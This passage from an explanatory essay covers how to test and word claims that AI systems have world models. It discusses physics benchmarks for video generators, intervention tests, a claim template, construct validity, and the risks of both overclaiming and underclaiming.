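The theorem assumes exact measurements, and noise can hide a state that the window would otherwise reveal. The measured quantity must also change with the state. For example, the total energy of a frictionless pendulum is constant, so no window of energy measurements would show where the pendulum was.

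### Realistic video and correct motion

The same problems arise with video generators, whose scenes are far more complicated. Many take a first frame and a text description and generate the frames that follow. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2024) proposed to answer the question in its title from the perspective of physical law. Such tests have multiplied since. *PhysQ2QBench* (2026), itself a benchmark of physical consistency, cites at least five others from 2026. Researchers needed new tests because, as *PhyGround* (2026) points out, the standard measures of video quality were not designed to detect violations of physical laws.

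Measuring motion in a generated video is difficult, since nobody knows the scale of the scene or how much time passes between frames. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by comparing two objects in the same scene. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down equally steep and rough slopes should arrive together. If a and b are quantities that should be equal, such as the two arrival times, the score is

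S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

Arrival times of 1 and 2 seconds give a score of 0.67. The researchers tested six generators on eight kinds of motion. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality, but did much worse on physics.

| Generator | Physics overall | Sliding blocks | Falling balls | Pendulums | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
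| Omni | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The collision column gives the share of scenes in which the correct block travelled farther. Guessing would pick the correct block about half the time, so scores near zero probably include many videos in which the collision failed altogether. Thozhiyoor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't automatically separate missing or deformed objects from genuine violations of physics. They also say that larger networks are no more consistent, but the overall score rose with size in both families they compared, doubling in one.

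*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It tests eight generators on 40 tasks covering mechanics, light, liquids, melting, magnetism and other topics. The best, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100, and the weakest averaged 18.81. Up to 15 points come from a visual consistency check and the other 85 from measurements of the physics.

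Free fall shows the difference between consistency and correct physics most clearly. Every video passed the consistency check, so the ball stayed recognizable and moved without obvious jumps. But a ball dropped from rest should fall four times as far in twice the time, and the videos mostly failed this test. The average total was 26.61, which leaves only about 14 to 17 out of 100 for the physics.

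Performance also varied widely between tasks. All eight generators scored above 93 on connected vessels, where the liquid has to settle at the same level. On charged spheres that should push each other apart, two scored above 97 and the other six scored 15 or less. Saying that video models do or don't "understand physics" would hide these differences.

The measurements seem sound, since animations that Gao and colleagues built to obey the laws averaged 97.5 for physics. Human viewers are less reliable. When two people ranked pairs of videos by physical correctness, they agreed only 57% of the time. In the *Principia* study, the best of four AI judges, all vision-language models that take images and text as input, distinguished correct from incorrect motion only about 66% of the time.

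Another approach is to compare generated videos with real recordings, as Physics-IQ does for 66 experiments, each filmed twice to show how much a real outcome varies. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found unclear prompts for about a third of its 198 test videos. Some prompts described the experiment incorrectly, so even a perfect model could not have predicted the result. After they corrected the prompts, cleaned up the recordings and changed the scoring, roughly a quarter of the pairs in a ranking of six generators changed order (a Kendall correlation of 0.46 with the old ranking). On the corrected version, the top score among 17 models in mid-September 2026 was 45.5%, which *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports for its own model.

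All these tests score the finished video. They show that current generators simulate many simple experiments unreliably, but they don't show whether the networks encode the correct motion internally and lose it while producing the frames.

### Which factors to vary

A single score can't show why a model failed. A more informative test is to change one property of the world at a time and check whether the model's prediction changes as it should.

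| Factor | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Repaint a rolling ball | The motion stays the same |
| Mass | Double the mass of one block | No change when it slides down a slope, but a different result in a collision |
| Friction | Halve the friction under a sliding block | It slides twice as far before stopping |
| Occlusion | Roll a ball behind a screen | It reappears at the right time and place |
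| Horizon | Predict 10, 100 and 1,000 steps ahead | The error stays within a limit chosen in advance |

Mass is especially useful to test because it affects motion in some situations but not others. A model that has learned "heavier things move faster" would fail on the slope, and one that ignores mass would fail in the collision.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source platform for this kind of test. It can change colours, lighting, shapes and occlusion and, where the simulator allows, mass, friction and gravity. The researchers demonstrated it on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The systems they tested learn to predict the effects of actions and use those predictions to plan.

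With no changes, a system called LeWM succeeded in 50.8% of these runs. Its success rate fell to 6% when the background colour changed, 22% when the agent's size changed and 12% when the block's shape changed. The background colour has no effect on how the block moves, so LeWM probably failed to recognize the scene, and its knowledge of the dynamics might still have been correct. The size and shape results are harder to interpret because those changes can also alter the motion. The published results include no runs with altered mass or friction. Such runs would test the dynamics more directly, because mass and friction can change the motion without changing the first frame.

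Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error did not reliably indicate whether a plan would succeed. Successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors, even under strong changes to the scene. Averaging gives equal weight to all errors of the same size, but a one-centimetre error matters much more when the agent is about to touch the block than when it is crossing empty space.

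## Wording and reviewing a claim about world models

A sound experiment can still lead to a badly worded claim. Most of the overclaims described so far left out a condition that was clear from the experiment, such as the game, the size of the network or the kind of probe. Authors can avoid this by filling in a short template, and reviewers can use the same template to find what is missing.

### Six things a claim should name

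| Part of the claim | What to state |
|---|---|
| System and training | Which network, which version, and what it trained on |
| Kind of world | Whether the state is hidden, random or continuous |
| Sense of "world model" | The current state only, or also the effects of actions |
| Evidence | Decoding, intervention, consistent behaviour or transfer |
| Conditions tested | Types of input, length of run, baselines |
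| Nearest untested condition | The smallest change to the test that might break the result |

The four kinds of evidence support different verbs. Decoding shows that a network "encodes" something, and an intervention shows that the network "uses" it. Consistent behaviour shows that its outputs fit a single world, and transfer shows that an ability survives a change of task or world. One kind of evidence can't replace another. For example, the random-walk network had an accurate map of Manhattan but still made wrong turns.

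The last row, which names a nearby untested condition, is the least familiar. Every experiment leaves almost everything untested, so readers learn very little from a remark that "future work should explore other domains." A nearby condition is more useful because it shows where the claim might fail first. For Othello-GPT, the untested question could be whether an edited board stays correct over the next few moves.

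Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, propose a similar template for safety claims. Authors fill in the operating assumptions and model version, what the method changes, the metric and test data, and how far towards real-world consequences the evidence reaches. Wang and colleagues mark a claim with an empty field as incomplete rather than guess what its authors meant. Reviewers of world-model claims could sensibly do the same.

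### Three claims before and after

The "before" versions here are invented, but each resembles claims in circulation. The first concerns Othello-GPT.

> **Before:** Othello-GPT proves that language models build models of the world.
>
> **After:** An eight-layer transformer, trained only to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games of Othello, encodes the current board and uses it to predict legal moves. The list of moves fully determines the board. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of tiles correctly, and editing one tile in the activations changed the predicted next moves almost exactly as the rules require. The experiments did not test whether an edited board stays correct over later moves. They show that next-token training can produce a representation of state, but not how often it does so in models trained on ordinary text.

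The new version is narrower in scope but makes a stronger claim about the network, because "uses" is a stronger verb than "encodes". The interventions justify that verb. A headline must be much shorter, but it can still name the system and the world, as in "Small network trained on Othello moves keeps track of the board".

The second claim concerns the poker network.

> **Before:** Transformers trained on poker form beliefs about their opponents' hidden cards.
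>
> **After:** An 87-million-parameter transformer was trained to fill in gaps in the records of over two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. It contains some information about a player's chance of winning. With the opponents' cards masked, a nonlinear probe's predictions of that chance correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulation. The researchers reported no comparison with an untrained network and no intervention results, so the probe may compute part of the estimate itself, and the network may not use the information. They did not test whether the network assigns probabilities to the hands an opponent might hold.

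The missing evidence is easy to specify, because Kamel and colleagues list in an appendix what they would expect from a network that tracks beliefs. A linear probe should be able to read the log-odds of hidden hands, editing those readings should change the predicted bets, and new evidence should shift the log-odds by simple addition:

ln(odds after a bet) = ln(odds before) + ln( p(bet | strong hand) / p(bet | weak hand) )

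In the earlier example, an opponent bets 80% of the time with a strong hand and 20% of the time with a weak one. Each bet should raise the reading by ln 4, or about 1.39, whatever its previous value. A probe could produce the same increase by counting bets, so a good test would include situations in which the same bet means different things. If the network passed, the "before" sentence would be close to correct for that network.

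The third claim concerns a general-purpose model from 2026.

> **Before:** GPT-5.6 Sol has a world model.
>
> **After:** Given a true record of everything so far, GPT-5.6 Sol can often predict how an interactive environment will respond to an agent's next action. Its one-step predictions in seven environments scored 69.5 out of 100 with prompting alone, and 75.9 when it also had a reference built from recorded interactions and an explicit record of the state. These scores are behavioural evidence of how well the model predicts the effects of actions, and they don't show what it represents internally. The test did not cover runs in which the model must continue from its own predictions.

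That untested condition matters a good deal because, as Zidan and colleagues note, language models' errors build up over long simulated runs. The first row of the template is also harder to fill in for a commercial model, since outsiders seldom know what data it was trained on. The claim should at least give the model's version, the test date and the settings.

### From a score to an ability

The template leaves open whether a score measures the ability named in the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question with two terms from psychological testing. A criterion is something researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from a particular algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that they can only infer.

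A reviewer can ask whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct, whether it concerns the same property that the test measured, and whether it depends on an intermediate construct. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra problems requires a small inference, because the techniques overlap. The claim that it reasons like a human expert requires a much larger inference, and so needs much more evidence.

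For Othello-GPT, the smallest generalization is from one set of random games to another. A claim about games between human players generalizes further, and a claim about the physical world generalizes much further because it assumes that success in Othello reflects a general ability to build world models.

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five forms of validity, which translate into questions about the board-game work.

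| Form of validity | Question | What the board-game evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover the relevant cases? | Random games contain few long captures |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with other accepted measures or predict outcomes? | Not in checkers, where a network that seldom played legally had an equally readable board |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the intended ability and nothing else? | Fairly well for linear "mine" and "yours" probes |
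| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Less clearly for the Othello network trained on human games |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Depends on who uses the claim and for what |

Evidence with a weak answer in one row can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a test that fails to measure reasoning can still support a narrower claim.

Benchmark authors often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers analysed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. They selected these from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, after keyword and automated screening. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability to be measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the papers had an agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522). Only 53.4% of the papers gave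 evidence that the benchmark measured the ability, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These shares are approximate because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also covers papers only up to 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

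Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts. Applied to world models, it would read roughly as follows:

1. Define the phenomenon and say what it excludes. An author might state that the effects of actions don't count.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. Comparisons with an untrained network and with the raw input help here.
3. Choose representative tasks, and test rare cases such as long captures separately.
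4. Explain the limits of reused material. Several Othello studies examine the same original networks, so they aren't fully independent.
5. Check for contamination, meaning test items that the model met in training. A general-purpose model may have read many published chess games.
6. Report uncertainty, especially when a result comes from a few training runs.
7. Analyse the errors. An illegal chess move can come from losing track of a piece or from overlooking a check.
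8. Justify the test as a measure of the phenomenon.

They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they recommend publishing the answers along with a reason for each item skipped.

### What makes a test of an ability valid?

Even a completed checklist doesn't settle what it means for a test to measure an ability such as having a world model. There are three influential accounts, which Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares:

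- **Causal.** The ability must really exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. Denny Borsboom defended this view in 2004.
- **Inferential.** The evidence must justify a particular interpretation and use of the score. This view comes from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane.
- **Nomological.** The ability is defined by its expected relations to other abilities and to observable results, and the scores must show those relations. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed this in 1955.

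Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models. The causal account requires proof that something like reasoning exists inside a model, but research on how networks work internally has mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition. The inferential account does little to define the ability. He therefore recommends mapping the expected relations before building any test. Researchers would then validate tests of individual tasks, check that scores rise and fall together where the map predicts, and revise the tests or the map when they don't.

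Existing results only partly fit the expectation that networks with more accurate internal boards will play legally more often after detours and learn new tasks about the board faster. In checkers, probe scores didn't track legal play. In Manhattan, one network had low compression scores despite having an accurate internal map.

A mismatch like this could mean that the test is poor or that the expectation was wrong. Freiesleben thinks we should often suspect the test first, and for the Manhattan network the test did turn out to be at fault.

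Freiesleben's case against the causal account is weaker for Othello-GPT. Researchers have found the model's representation of the board, changed it and seen the predictions change, whereas nobody can point to "reasoning" in a neural network. For most situations a general-purpose model handles, researchers have no comparable description of the state to look for, so a network of tested relations is the more practical standard. He also notes a proposal to treat the three accounts as complementary.

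### Matching the wording to the result

Calling a model "state of the art" also often overstates its results. Readers may expect the model to win by a meaningful margin on most tasks, without depending on a few favourable ones, but leaderboards usually compare only average scores.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested these expectations on ten public leaderboards by comparing up to 20 top models on each, two at a time. The model with the better average had to show more than a negligible effect size, win more than 60% of the tasks, and keep its lead when any fifth of the datasets was removed. Depending on the leaderboard, it failed at least one of these checks in 39% to 75% of pairs. Because failing a single check was enough to be counted, these figures don't mean that the lower-ranked model was better.

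Similarly, in the *Principia* test of video generators, Wan2.2-14B ranked just ahead of Omni overall but behind it on sliding blocks, pendulums and collisions. A report could accurately say that Wan2.2-14B "ranks first on this benchmark", but not that it "has the best model of physics". Oh recommends wording limited to the benchmark, together with win rates and effect sizes, because readers can take even "ranks first" as a claim of general superiority.

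Claims about whole agents need a further distinction. Wang and colleagues sort evidence by what it isolates:

- **E1:** the learned predictor itself, or its contribution to planning or learning
- **E2:** a neighbouring component, such as a controller
- **E3:** the behaviour of the whole system, without isolating the world model
- **E4:** background material

Separately, they record whether the result concerns the model's predictions, its plans, its executed behaviour or its long-term operation. The E labels are categories, not grades, so E1 evidence isn't automatically better than E3. Their example is OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. Its E1 evidence covers predictions and plans but doesn't establish that a car using the system would drive safely.

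The labels help prevent the common mistake of inferring an accurate world model from a good score. For example, DreamerV3's higher BankHeist score with part of the scene hidden was evidence about the agent's behaviour but provided little evidence about its predictions.

A paper can also mislead when every sentence in it is accurate. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Hongmin Li (2026) separates the literal claim, which is the exact wording, from the implied claim that readers take from the title, figures or press release. Li gives the example of the widely repeated statement that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, discovered 43 new materials. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the laboratory demonstrated an automated way to propose, make and analyse target compounds. Whether the compounds were new depends on corrected identification, database checks and independent review.

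For this reason, a limitation should appear in the same place as the wording that suggests a broader claim. If a title implies that a finding covers language models in general, a caveat on page nine won't correct that impression. Li also recommends pairing each supported claim with a statement of the stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support.

Li's own scale for claims fits world models less well. Its seven levels run from a proposed hypothesis to a practical application, with support from interventions at the fifth and results that hold across many conditions at the sixth. The Othello work has strong evidence from interventions, but only in one tiny world, so a single level can't describe both the strength of the evidence and its scope, which the template separates.

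### Claiming too little

A claim that is too weak can also do harm. If officials hear that language models can't keep track of a changing situation, they may not prepare for models that can. *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, a 2021 paper, gave reasons for caution in reporting how language systems fail, and the same caution applies to claims about world models.

Li's formal definition of calibration helps to explain why excessive caution is also an error. Let ↓C be the set of claims no stronger than an original claim C, and L(E) the set of claims that the evidence E supports. The calibrated versions of C are

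Cal(C, E) = the strongest claims in ↓C ∩ L(E)

An author who corrects an overclaim should therefore stop at the strongest version that the evidence supports. There may be several, such as one with a narrower scope and one with a weaker verb. "Some activations in Othello-GPT correlate with board positions" is true, but it leaves out the intervention results. The formula can only weaken a claim, so it can't fix one that was too weak from the start, and reviewers have to check separately whether the evidence supports a stronger claim.

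Negative claims need the same template. "Language models have no coherent world model, as the Manhattan study showed" generalizes from a few networks trained on taxi routes to language models in general. A better version is "Networks trained on shortest routes through Manhattan usually failed when detours replaced a tenth of their turns. A network trained on random walks handled most detours, and researchers later found an accurate map inside it."

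Both kinds of substitution can occur in the same paragraph. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews the debate about large language models by citing the Othello work for what transformers can represent and the Manhattan work for how fragile they are. Both experiments, however, used small networks, each trained for a single task.

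Claims about "AI" can also remain in use after the models they were based on have been replaced. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often papers generalize from the models they tested to AI in general. They searched OpenAlex, an index of research papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks, mainly in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They also used it to record whether each abstract's conclusion was about the tested models or about AI as a class.

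To correct the language model's mistakes, the two authors independently coded a sample of abstracts, and another language model helped to settle their disagreements. The resulting set of 231 abstracts showed how often the automated labels were wrong. In outline, the correction is

corrected share = F × p(general | flagged) + (1 − F) × p(general | not flagged)

where F is the share of abstracts that the language model flagged as general. With invented figures, if it flagged 40% of abstracts, and 90% of those and 20% of the others were really general, the corrected share would be 0.36 + 0.12, or 48%. The actual estimate was 52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.3% to 57.9%.

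Many of these papers tested models that others had already overtaken. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed one 180 days before publication, and the 10.45-point gap depends on that assumption. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so it is much more certain that the tested models lagged than how far they lagged.

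The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor doesn't cover world-model research specifically, and it doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested older models than papers with positive ones. Any report of a result, positive or negative, should include the model's name and the test date.

### Objections to strict wording

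Careful wording can obscure real progress, since readers can miss a finding among too many qualifications, and Oh accepts that cautious authors are at a disadvantage when competing with bolder ones. Authors can avoid much of this problem by first saying what the system does and then giving the main limit in the next sentence. Precise terms also make progress easier to see. If "has a world model" describes both a readable Othello board and a simulator that an agent can plan with, readers can't tell from the phrase that the second is a much greater achievement.

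Every test is narrow, including the ones that critics prefer. This is a problem only when a narrow test has to support a broad claim, and the remedy is to add tests that differ in relevant ways. Simply adding more tests may not help. On MMLU, a benchmark with questions in 57 subjects, Oh found that the share of fragile comparisons stayed about the same whether the analysis used 7 subjects or all of them. One good test with hidden cards would do more to settle doubts about hidden state than tests on ten more board games.

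The third objection, that "world model" is an accepted technical term, is correct. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) defines a world model as something that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, and describes a system in which a language model uses records of earlier AI research experiments to predict how new proposals will turn out. Zidan and colleagues describe a similar use in WebDreamer, where a language model predicts the results of possible browser actions before the agent chooses one.

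In these systems, "world model" is the name of a role, and a component can have that role even if it predicts badly. "We used a language model as a world model" therefore describes only the system's design. Saying that "the language model has a world model" reports a finding, which needs evidence.

A paper can easily mix the two uses. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026), a paper on predicting the effects of marketing, treats it as an open question whether language models acquire world models from text. It cites Othello-GPT as part of the evidence that language models can represent states, and correctly describes Othello as a synthetic task. It then uses criticisms of language models to argue for building explicit world models. Within a page, "world model" refers to a board state that can be read from a network's activations, a general grasp of how the world works, and a component that engineers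 design. A short definition at each change of meaning would prevent the confusion.

### Checks that need no experiments

A reviewer can compare the nouns in the title and abstract with those in the methods. If the abstract refers to "language models" and the methods describe one small network trained on one game, the abstract's scope is broader than the study's. The reviewer can then match each verb to a result. For example, "uses" needs an intervention, and "predicts the effects of actions" needs a test in which the actions vary. Oh suggests that reviewers ask whether the wording accurately reflects the reported statistics, which they can do without running anything. Venues could add that question to their review forms. Medicine has used similar reporting rules for decades, including the CONSORT checklist for clinical trials and the GRADE system, which rates the quality of evidence separately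 from the strength of a recommendation.

Journalists can ask the researchers which model they tested, when, and on what task, and then put the task in the headline. They can also ask what "plays", "knows" or "understands" meant in the experiment. If "plays Othello" meant "makes legal moves", readers should know that. Asking the researchers to name the nearest condition they didn't test often produces a more informative quotation than asking what the result means for AI.

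Policy staff usually need to know whether a result applies to a particular product in use. They can check whether the test used the same version and settings, whether it included hidden information and chance events if the real task does, and whether it measured predictions or actual behaviour. These checks can matter legally. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the high-risk class have more obligations. When a supplier says that a product "has a world model", staff can send back the six-part template and treat any empty row as a gap in the evidence.
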